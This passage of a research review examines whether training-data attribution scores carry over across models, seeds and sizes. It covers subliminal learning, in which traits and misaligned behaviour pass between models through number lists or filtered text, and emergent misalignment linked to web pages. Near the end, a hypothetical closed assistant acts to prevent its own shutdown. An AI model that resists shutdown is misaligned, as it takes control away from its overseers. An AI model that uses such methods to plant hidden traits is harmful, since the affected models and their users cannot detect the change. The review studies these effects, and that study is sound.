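| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In three of the models, rewriting the bottom examples had a larger effect than rewriting the top ones. This makes sense if many of the top examples already contained refusals, leaving less to change. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, which Luo and colleagues note fits its partly reversed ranking. The overlap between Gemma's bottom set and the other models' top sets can explain only part of this, because each of those top sets contains less than a sixth of Gemma's bottom set.

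They then used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models. Rewriting these examples generally changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random ones. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with the model's own ranking, depending on the model, the stage of training and whether the examples came from the top or bottom of the ranking.

This experiment is good evidence that a small model can find examples worth rewriting for a larger model or one from another family, but much weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from. Rewriting replaces the answer whose influence the score estimates, so the experiment measures the effect of a new answer to the same question. Questions about something unknowable are well suited to teaching any model to decline.

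The rewriting test also can't detect a reversed sign. Replacing the examples' answers with refusals made the models refuse more often, whether the examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In a comparison of selection methods on OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute value of their scores worked about as well as ranking them by the signed scores. A ranking taken from another model could therefore have many wrong signs and still do well on the test.

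Topic probably does not explain the whole result. Luo and colleagues also selected examples whose internal representations most strongly marked the question as unanswerable. Giving these examples compliant answers reduced declining about as much as using the influence ranking did. Giving them refusals increased it much less, perhaps because many already had refusals as answers.

### Deleting or doubling the same examples

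If the high-scoring examples are the source of a model's tendency to decline, removing them should make it decline less often. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting the selected examples and, in the reverse test, doubling their weight in training. Neither change reliably had the predicted effect, even when the ranking came from the same model. The effects were unstable during training, often no larger than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, or changing how much extra weight they received, did not produce a consistent pattern.

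In a second experiment, OLMo2-7B with ordinary training scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to strengthen refusals lowered the score to 0.816, while doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken refusals raised it to 0.863. These differences are small and vary across benchmarks, so they suggest unreliable predictions more than consistently reversed ones. Replacing the answers to the top examples with compliant ones lowered the score to 0.416.

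Because the predictions failed, the overlap between the two OLMo models' top lists is only weak evidence that the shared texts caused the behaviour. A text can rank highly for both models even if removing it would make little difference to either, perhaps because similar refusals remain in the data. The experiment does not show whether the predictions failed because the scores were estimated inaccurately or because the scores and the test measure different things, but either problem would weaken the evidence.

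### Agreement between methods across models

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found a pattern that was stable across models, but it concerned the attribution methods rather than the training examples. The study compared 12 ways of scoring training documents. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For every combination, they scored 1,000 random documents.

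Schoenegger and Roth found that methods of the same kind tended to agree more, and methods of different kinds agreed little. They measured agreement with rank correlations and by testing whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

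They then checked whether this pattern depended on the base model. For each model, they built a tree that joined the methods in order of agreement, starting with the closest pair. They compared the trees in pairs by correlating the levels at which each pair of methods joined. When the trees were based on rank correlations, the average correlation between two models' trees ranged from 0.74 on the maths data to 0.95 on a reading-comprehension dataset. The base model explained almost none of the variation in the rank correlations between methods.

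This does not mean that the influence scores themselves were stable. Suppose methods X and Y rank four documents on two models:

| Document | X on model A | Y on model A | X on model B | Y on model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Methods X and Y have a rank correlation of 0.8 on both model A and model B, but each method ranks the documents in exactly opposite orders on the two models. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare one method's scores for the same documents across models, which is the comparison a proxy depends on.

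Part of the stability also comes from the design. The embedding and word-overlap methods never use the fine-tuned model, so changing the base model cannot change their scores for a given document. Ten of the 66 possible pairs of methods pair two of these, and agreement within those ten can vary only with the sample of documents.

The prediction test can also hide reversed signs, because it fits a separate weight for each query and that weight can be negative. One method could therefore predict another perfectly while ranking the documents in the opposite order. This may help explain why a Hessian-based method had almost no rank correlation with the plain gradient methods but predicted their pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth, however, attribute the difference to how the Hessian reweights the scores.

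Word overlap can also produce agreement between models that have learned different things. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) reports some agreement between K-FAC influence scores and BM25 keyword search near the top of the rankings for several language models, including versions of GPT-2, OLMo and Gemma. A keyword ranking is the same for every model, so shared keyword matches could account for some of the overlap that Luo and colleagues found, but they did not report how much.

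The low agreement between kinds of method also makes selective reporting possible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about data influence.

### Number sequences that change only some models

Training experiments can show whether the same data affect two models differently, without relying on influence scores. The clearest cases come from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

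*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model's preference passed to students with the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues attributed this difference to whether the teacher and student share starting weights.

Let *a* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of an untrained student by about *Ja*. If the student takes a gradient step with learning rate η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*Ja*. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's change is

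*a*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Ja*) = η‖*Ja*‖²

which is never negative. Even on lists of numbers, the step moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the models have different starting weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument no longer applies. The derivation leaves out the randomness of sampled text, but it explains why the base model could matter so much.

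In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same one million number sequences. Another copy of the Qwen model had written the sequences under an instruction to love cats. After training, the Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama model named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

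Each setting had only one seed, but the gap is large and also appeared in runs on 200,000 of the sequences with two seeds per student. With perfect influence scores, the sequences would rank as a major source of the Qwen model's preference and a minor source of the Llama model's. An investigator who used Llama as a proxy for Qwen would therefore have little reason to suspect the sequences, however accurate the attribution method. Searching for words about cats would not help either, because the sequences contain only numbers.

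Training settings can produce an equally large gap within one model. When Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student on 25,800 sequences, it named cats 3% of the time if they updated all its weights and 87% of the time if they trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which limits the update to each weight matrix to a single direction. With 500,000 sequences, the student acquired the preference strongly under both methods. Even the correct base model can therefore be a poor proxy if the fine-tuning method differs.

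### How much the models have to share

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined several differences between base models separately. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, including versions of Pythia that differ only in their initial weights or in the order of their pretraining text. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students with various settings on numbers from a teacher with a trait, and trained control students on numbers from a model without it.

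The table shows the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did. For those students, it also shows the median increase over their matched controls, in percentage points. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 6% of students above every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
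| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
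| Different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
| Pythia 160 million and 410 million | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The trait passed from teacher to student in every condition, so the two models do not need to share initial weights, corpus, size or architecture. But the effect was usually much weaker when the models differed. The medians overstate the typical effect because they exclude students that did not exceed every control.

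The Pythia models in the second row have the same architecture, initial weights and pretraining text, and differ only in the order of that text during training. This difference alone reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 6.0. The effect of fine-tuning data can therefore depend on random choices made during pretraining, and an outsider who uses a proxy for a closed model cannot reproduce those choices.

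Results varied widely between runs around these averages. The largest increase was 85.7 points for Pythia models with a different data order and 61.1 for those that also had different initial weights. Swapping teacher and student could make the effect much stronger or weaker, even when both had the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues caution that many of their strongest results between Pythia models came after long fine-tuning that made the students worse at modelling ordinary text.

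One explanation is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and that this direction is partly specific to the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests this by shifting a model's activations in the direction associated with a trait and measuring how well the model then predicts text from a model with that trait. The shift reliably improved predictions of text from the same model but helped less reliably with text from another. Training on the numbers could therefore push the teacher's own base model towards the trait much more strongly than other models.

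### Effects carried by the meaning of the text

Ordinary language seems to affect different models more consistently, and Feng and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that support this. Shah and colleagues found that influence through natural language carries over to a different model more readily than influence through numbers. Draganov and colleagues found an effect they call phantom transfer, in which a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions passed on preferences across model families even after the researchers removed answers that seemed to reveal the preference.

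The filtered answers may still have contained hints that any language model can pick up. For a set of answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues listed words such as "grace" and "reverence" that suggest the subject without naming it. About one answer in 200 contained a listed word. When a different AI model judged a sample of the answers, it rejected about half of those with a listed word and 2% of the others. Students trained on a new set of answers that this model had accepted named Catholicism about half as often, at least with rank-1 adapters. The result comes from one seed, but it suggests that part of the effect depended on meaning.

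Tang and colleagues found related evidence when they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of on the numbers it wrote. The students wrote the training text themselves, and the researchers removed references to the target animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of them, the teacher was more effective than one built from the student's own base model.

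The teacher's preference could still show up as higher probabilities for animal words that never appeared in the text. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Almost none of the effect then passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, but some remained when teacher and student had the same base model. This fits the idea that models share the meaning of animal names but not the subtler signals.

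The most encouraging result for proxies comes from a method called logit-linear selection, which uses one model to choose training data that can influence others. The data are pairs of responses to a question *x*, with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. A researcher gives the scoring model an instruction *s* that describes a trait, and measures how much the instruction increases its preference for *y*⁺:

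*w* = [log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*, *s*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *s*)] − [log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

If the difference in log-probability is 0.2 without the instruction and 1.5 with it, the pair scores 1.3. The researcher then trains another model on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for misaligned behaviour. Training on these pairs increased the chosen trait in that model and in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1, compared with both the original models and models trained on random pairs.

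This experiment used responses from an existing dataset, whereas Luo and colleagues had to rewrite answers to get a reliable effect from OLMo2-1B's ranking. It is therefore better evidence that the same text can push different models in the same direction. It also changed the training data much more, because the students trained only on selected pairs, while Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of 2.5% of a broad dataset. The experiment does not show that the five models would have ranked the individual pairs similarly.

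Training on natural-language text does not always transfer an effect between model families. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model (the teacher) to count letters in phrases, then collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out text about counting letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised the accuracy of another copy of the same Qwen model from 27.3% to 44.1%. Training on a set of the teacher's answers had no measurable effect on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which scored 9.5% afterward, compared with 9.3% for a control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

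## Scores for groups of documents across seeds and sizes

An investigator who can't reliably name the document behind an answer may still be able to name the kind of document, such as fiction or scientific writing. Khaddaj and colleagues found much closer agreement between model sizes for whole datasets than for single examples, which suggests that claims about groups are safer. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives a more basic reason to use groups. Removing one document among billions should barely change the result of a well-behaved training procedure, so the influence of a single document may not be meaningful.

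### How summing reduces noise

Most attribution methods are additive, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Suppose that each of *m* documents has the same true effect *a*, and that each score also contains an independent error with standard deviation σ. The effects add up to *ma*. The errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √*m* σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

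*ma* / (√*m* σ) = √*m* × *a*/σ

If *a* is a tenth of σ, a single score is almost all noise, but the sum over 400 documents has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. Similarly, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that when models are retrained, the measured effect of leaving out a group is more stable than the effect of leaving out one example.

Real documents in a group have different effects, and some of their errors are the same. Let *G* be the variance, across groups, of the effect that a group's members share, and *D* the variance of each document's own lasting effect. Let *C* be the variance of errors that a whole group shares within one run, and *N* the variance of independent errors. If these parts are unrelated, the expected correlation between the groups' average scores in two runs is

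(*G* + *D*/*m*) / (*G* + *D*/*m* + *C* + *N*/*m*)

For large groups this approaches *G*/(*G* + *C*), so adding more documents does not reduce shared errors. Averaging over runs would reduce *C*, but errors that recur in every run would remain in *G*.

Random groups have no shared part, so *G* and *C* are zero. The *m* then cancels, leaving *D*/(*D* + *N*), the same correlation as for single documents. Grouping therefore makes a ranking more stable only if the members have something in common.

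### A direct comparison on synthetic tables

*From Behavior to Provenance* compares the two kinds of stability using a small tabular foundation model, which learns from many tables to fill in missing labels in a new one. The researchers trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each a table with some labelled rows and some rows to predict. The program that generated the tasks also recorded how it made each one. According to *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), the program uses five families of mechanism, such as decision trees and neural networks. It can also add missing values, hidden common causes, or shortcuts, which are columns that predict the label well in the labelled rows but poorly in the others.

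The researchers scored every task and averaged the scores of tasks that shared a mechanism. They repeated this with other seeds and checkpoints and computed the average Spearman correlation between the rankings.

| Method | Single tasks | Averages by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

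Grouping helped every method, but only modestly. If tasks with the same mechanism had the same true effect and independent errors, averaging two of them would raise a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92, and averaging 100 would raise it to 0.998. Most mechanisms probably occur in hundreds of the 5,000 tasks, so the modest gains mean that either much of the stable signal belonged to individual tasks or tasks with the same mechanism shared errors. The grouped rankings probably cover few mechanisms, and in a short list, swapping a few neighbours can change the correlation by as much as the gains in the table.

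The figures for single tasks are also unusually high compared with Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results for single images. Each task is a whole table whose score averages over many rows, so a single task is already a small group. The main behaviour studied was average performance on 22 real datasets, not a single answer. Some of the rankings may also have come from checkpoints of the same run, which would make them more alike.

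### Errors that a whole group shares

Influence functions make one such error because they estimate the effect of removing each example on its own. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effects.

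An exact formula from Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, makes the reason visible. For a regression line with one input *x*, removing a set *S* changes the slope by

(sum of *xᵢrᵢ* over the examples in *S*) / (sum of *xᵢ*² over the examples that remain)

where *rᵢ* is the vertical distance of example *i* from the line. The numerator adds up like a score. But the denominator, which measures how firmly the remaining examples hold the line in place, shrinks with every example removed.

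Suppose *x*² adds up to 100 over all the data, and ten similar examples each have an *x*² of 5 and an *xr* of 1. An influence function divides by the full 100, so it gives each example a score of 0.01 and the group a score of 0.10. Removing all ten leaves a total *x*² of only 50, so the slope changes by 10/50, or 0.20. Summing the scores cannot correct this, because each one is too low for the same reason. Groups still rank in the right order if their errors are similar, but Koh and colleagues show that this need not happen.

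Shared errors can also produce a result that is stable and wrong. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and learned from the differences in their rewards. Early in training, some answers containing the made-up word "QZXBT" received a bonus. Nautiyal then tried to find those answers by scoring whole training steps, which gave every answer in a step the same score.

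The attribution methods beat random choice with all three seeds, mostly by separating steps that changed the model from steps that didn't. About 40% of the answers they picked had received the bonus, compared with 9% for a random choice. Ranking the steps by gradient length alone, without any reference to "QZXBT", worked about as well for the same reason. The bonus created differences in reward, and a step without such differences doesn't change the model. Among the steps that did change the model, every method was close to chance.

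For single answers, the results changed with the seed. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with the made-up word above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. Chance would give 0.5. With the three seeds, a score based on gradient direction got 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, while one based on gradient length got 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. The step scores were much more stable, but they reflected a property of the training method rather than the source of the behaviour.

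### Text that moves a model towards its final weights

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of claims about kinds of text. The test covers six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 runs from PolyPythias, a collection of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Each of these 18 configurations has 154 public checkpoints.

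Their measure is the contribution of an example, meaning how far its update moves the model towards the weights it has at the end of training. Let θ be the current weights, θ* the final weights, Δₖ the movement caused by example *k*, and Δ the movement caused by its whole batch. The contribution is

*C*ₖ = 2Δₖ · (θ* − θ) − Δₖ · Δ

The contributions in a batch add up exactly to the reduction in the squared distance to θ*. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is now 0 and will end at 10. In the next batch, example A pushes it up by 3 and example B pushes it down by 2, so it moves to 1. The squared distance falls from 100 to 81. A's contribution is 60 − 3 = 57 and B's is −40 + 2 = −38, which add up to the reduction of 19.

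Contribution doesn't measure a document's influence on a particular behaviour, because the formula contains no query. A document can move many weights in the right direction without affecting a given answer, and a document that taught the model a rare fact may have a low contribution. The measure also takes the final weights as given, so it doesn't estimate where training would have ended without the document.

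Nishida and colleagues had to approximate the influence scores. They treated all examples between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them at the first, and they assumed plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimizer. They checked the effect of using checkpoints by retraining the 70-million-parameter model over three stretches of its training. The Pearson correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the early results are the least certain.

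For each stretch between checkpoints, they took 100 sequences from each of 26 subject areas and looked at which subjects made up the top and bottom 5% by contribution. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing texts were common in the bottom 5% during the first half of training, then became rarer there while books and literature became more common. In the top 5%, the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) texts tended to rise during training.

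### How far the shift held across sizes and seeds

Nishida and colleagues call this shift from literature to STEM broadly consistent across configurations. Their results by model size are more mixed:

| Model size | Bottom 5% by contribution | Top 5% by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million and 160 million | STEM share rises towards the end | No pattern common to all sizes |
| 410 million and 1.4 billion | STEM share falls later, literature share rises | Similar shifts in both models |
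| 6.9 billion and 12 billion | Same direction as above, usually with smaller changes | No pattern common to all sizes |

Near the end of training, the two smallest models moved in the opposite direction from the others. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly and that training stopped before they reached the later phase. This is plausible because the STEM share of the bottom 5% also rose before it fell in the larger models. But someone who used the 160-million-parameter model as a proxy for the 12-billion-parameter one would still draw the wrong conclusion about late training.

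The pattern was steadier across seeds. Three 160-million-parameter runs that differed in both initial weights and data order had similar curves, and so did two of three 410-million-parameter runs. The third had sudden jumps in its loss and unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) identified it in *PolyPythias* as one of only two outliers, both at this size. Excluding it is reasonable because a company would be unlikely to release a failed run, but that leaves only two runs at the larger size.

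Other 160-million-parameter runs varied one factor at a time. The curves were very similar when only the initial weights changed and differed a little more when only the data order changed. In small image classifiers, Karthikeyan and Søgaard found the reverse for most methods. Part of the difference between the curves for different data orders may come from sampling, because a new order also changes which text goes into each sequence. The bottom 5% holds only 130 sequences, so a subject's share of 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points in one stretch, although smoothing over ten stretches reduces this. Nishida and colleagues judged consistency from the curves and gave no correlation coefficients between runs.

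Van der Wal and colleagues also did not measure how stable the scores of single sequences were across seeds. They explain that the training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each data order produces different sequences. Researchers could still score one fixed set of texts on every run. Without that comparison, the experiment is evidence that patterns by subject are fairly stable across seeds, but not that they are more stable than the scores of single sequences.

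One test did concern single sequences. Nishida and colleagues kept the same 1.4-billion-parameter run but replaced the final weights, from step 143,000, with those from an earlier checkpoint:

| Checkpoint used as the end point | Spearman correlation with original scores | Top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% |
| Step 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% |
| Step 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% |
| Step 140,000 | 1.00 | 97% |

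The negative correlations are less surprising given that the figures average over five stretches of training, four of which come after step 30,000, when the model was moving away from that checkpoint. Still, the scores clearly depend on where training ends.

The shift also depends on the measure. Nishida and colleagues did not consistently find it when they used TracIn-style scores for how well the model predicted held-out text on a given subject. Early in training, texts on that subject were especially common among the highest scores. STEM texts were common among the lowest scores when the held-out text was about literature or hobbies. A statement such as "literature matters early" therefore describes movement towards the final weights and can't be applied to a particular answer.

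### How the groups are drawn

A group score cannot show which document is responsible. If a hundred documents have a total score of 50, each may have scored 0.5, or one may have scored 50 and the rest zero. Telling these cases apart requires scores for individual documents, which are unstable.

Those single scores can still contain information that is lost in the group average. In the tabular study, removing the highest-scoring tasks with shortcuts changed the model's performance in a test of shortcuts by 0.043, while removing the same number of randomly chosen tasks with shortcuts changed it by 0.016. All these tasks had the same label, so they would all have received the same score if scored by label.

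The ranking of groups also depends on whether a researcher adds or averages the documents' scores. A thousand documents with an average score of 0.1 have a total of 100, and ten documents with an average of 2 have a total of 20, so the first group ranks higher by total and the second by average. The tabular study used averages, and Nishida and colleagues took equal numbers of documents from each subject, so neither result reflects how much data of each kind the model saw.

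The method of grouping matters even when groups are the same size. Ley and colleagues put MNIST images into groups of 64. In the highest-scoring random groups, about half the images had positive individual scores and half had negative ones. When they grouped images with similar gradients, every image in the top group had a positive score. Such groups may be good for studying one model, but another model would have different gradients and therefore different groups. A comparison across models needs groups based on something outside the models, such as the source or subject of the text.

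Subject labels pose their own problem, because subjects also differ in other ways. Nishida and colleagues found that hard-to-predict text contributed more in the middle of training, but they could not separate the effect of subject from the effect of how hard the text was to predict. In the tabular study, one task can have several mechanisms, so a harmless mechanism may get a high score because it often occurs alongside an important one.

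The documents with the highest individual scores do not always form the group with the largest combined effect. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points, where the point that changes a regression line most when removed alone is not among the three that change it most when removed together.

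## From an open model's scores to a claim about a closed model

Suppose that a closed AI assistant, tested in an invented scenario, acts to prevent its own shutdown. An investigator scores a public web collection on an open model, and a short story about a computer that refuses to be switched off comes out on top. To conclude that the story shaped the closed model's choice, the investigator has to assume five things:

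1. The public collection contains the text that matters.
2. The closed model trained on that text or on close equivalents.
3. Both models acquired the behaviour from similar data.
4. The scores would be roughly the same with the closed model's seed, size, training settings and architecture.
5. Later training did not replace the cause.

Unstable scores are direct evidence against the fourth premise. They are also relevant to the third, because models whose scores still disagree after averaging over many seeds may have learned from different texts. The other three premises don't depend on whether scores are stable. For example, even if every open model gave the story the same score, the company might have filtered the story out of its training data.

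If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. Perfectly stable scores would make the fourth premise certain, but would raise that chance only to 41%.

### Unknown data and later training

An attribution method always ranks some text first, even when the real source is missing from the collection. Zhang and colleagues consider lacking the training data a more serious obstacle than lacking the model. They note that researchers without the training data more often study membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the data.

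In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) had the weights of their four models but not the training data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They found directions in the models' internal activations that produce such answers, then ranked a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open corpus, by how strongly each page activated those directions. Pages about villains, domination and manipulation often ranked high.

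Vetter and colleagues claim only to have found the kind of content that may have shaped these directions. When they reformatted human-written pages as answers to prompts and fine-tuned a model on them, at most 4.6% of its answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned on new question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same pages, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned, with little incoherence, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages. Both the subject of the pages and the form of the text therefore mattered. Neither result shows what effect the pages had during pretraining.

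The fifth premise concerns post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the data, raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. But after identical post-training, the model trained with these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without them. An attribution that is correct before post-training can therefore give the wrong direction of effect for the finished assistant.

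### Removing sentences from a prompt

Chlenski and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether open models can explain closed ones. They attributed answers to parts of the prompt rather than to training data, so their results apply only by analogy to using open models as proxies for training-data influence.

Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt they recorded the model's log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", then deleted one sentence and recorded the log-odds again. The sentence's attribution is the drop in log-odds, so a fall from 3.0 to 0.5 gives an attribution of 2.5. This method, called ablation, needs only the log-probabilities that some companies' services return. They repeated it for 27,516 segments in 3,270 prompts.

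The open models were Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The six models treated as closed were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The Llama models have public weights, but the researchers used them through a hosted service, so half of the 30 open–closed pairs do not include a truly closed model.

For these pairs, the median r² (the squared Pearson correlation) was 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions. The r² for attributions ranged from 0.03 to 0.56. Noise explains almost none of the shortfall, since repeated runs of the same models indicate that noise would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.91. The agreement is also well above what chance would produce. Across all pairs of models, the median r² for attributions to sentences from the passage was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when one model's attributions were shuffled among sentences with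 the same position, correct answer and model answers.

The gap between predictions and attributions narrowed when the researchers held the correct answer fixed:

| Prompts | Median r², predictions | Median r², attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.15 | 0.49 |

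The reason is that log-odds form two clusters, one for each answer. Suppose that on three prompts where the answer is "true", model A has log-odds of 4, 5 and 6 and model B has 6, 3 and 6. On three "false" prompts, each model has the same values with a minus sign. Within each answer the correlation is zero, but over all six prompts r² is 0.90, because both models separate the "true" prompts from the "false" ones. An attribution is a difference between two log-odds on nearly the same prompt, so the distance between the clusters cancels out. Selection also affects the last two rows of the table, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the predictions.

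If two models give the same answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that they do so for the same reasons. If the investigator's open model also resists shutdown, this alone gives little support to the third premise.

### Why attention patterns agreed

Attention weights measure how much a language model draws on each part of its input. Average attention per segment was strongly correlated between the open models, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's ablation effects.

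One reason is that attention weights are never negative, while a sentence's effect on the answer can be positive or negative. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the effects, attention explained 20% of the variation in effect size, partly because the question itself gets a lot of attention and has a large effect. For passage sentences alone, attention explained 14%.

The other reason lies in how a change inside the model affects the answer. If deleting a sentence moves the model's final internal state by Δ*z*, and *v* is the direction that separates "true" from "false", the attribution is

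‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

A large movement at right angles to *v* leaves the answer unchanged. Between open models, the sizes of the movements had a median r² of 0.84, but the cosines had a median of only 0.20. Much of the agreement on size came from the layout of the prompt, since deleting an instruction causes a large movement in every model. For passage sentences alone, the r² for size was 0.60. Two models can therefore process a text in similar ways and still differ in how it affects their answers.

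### When an open model explained GPT-4o well

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for prompts on which an open model is a good predictor of which sentence most influences a closed model. They ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. The two models matched on 47% of the remaining prompts. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which they matched.

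Agreement was much worse on errors that the open model did not share. In the top third, when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the closed model. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66% to 80% of the time. An investigator usually wants to explain an odd answer, so an open model that doesn't give the same answer is a poor one to start with.

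Attributions from open and closed models also matched less well for smaller pieces of text. For single words, the median r² between them fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar drop from whole datasets to single training examples.

Attributing an output to training data is probably harder than attributing it to the prompt. Both models receive exactly the same prompt, so the first two premises hold automatically, and no later training comes between the prompt and the output. The researchers could also delete a sentence from a closed model's prompt and measure the effect, but nobody outside the company can delete a document from its training data.

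### The case for using a proxy

The strongest argument for proxies is that developers train on much of the same web text. For this reason, Vetter and colleagues think the training data of their four models is likely to be similar in content to Dolma 3. A particular story may be missing from a closed model's data, but a company that trained on web crawls would have had to filter thoroughly to exclude every story like it.

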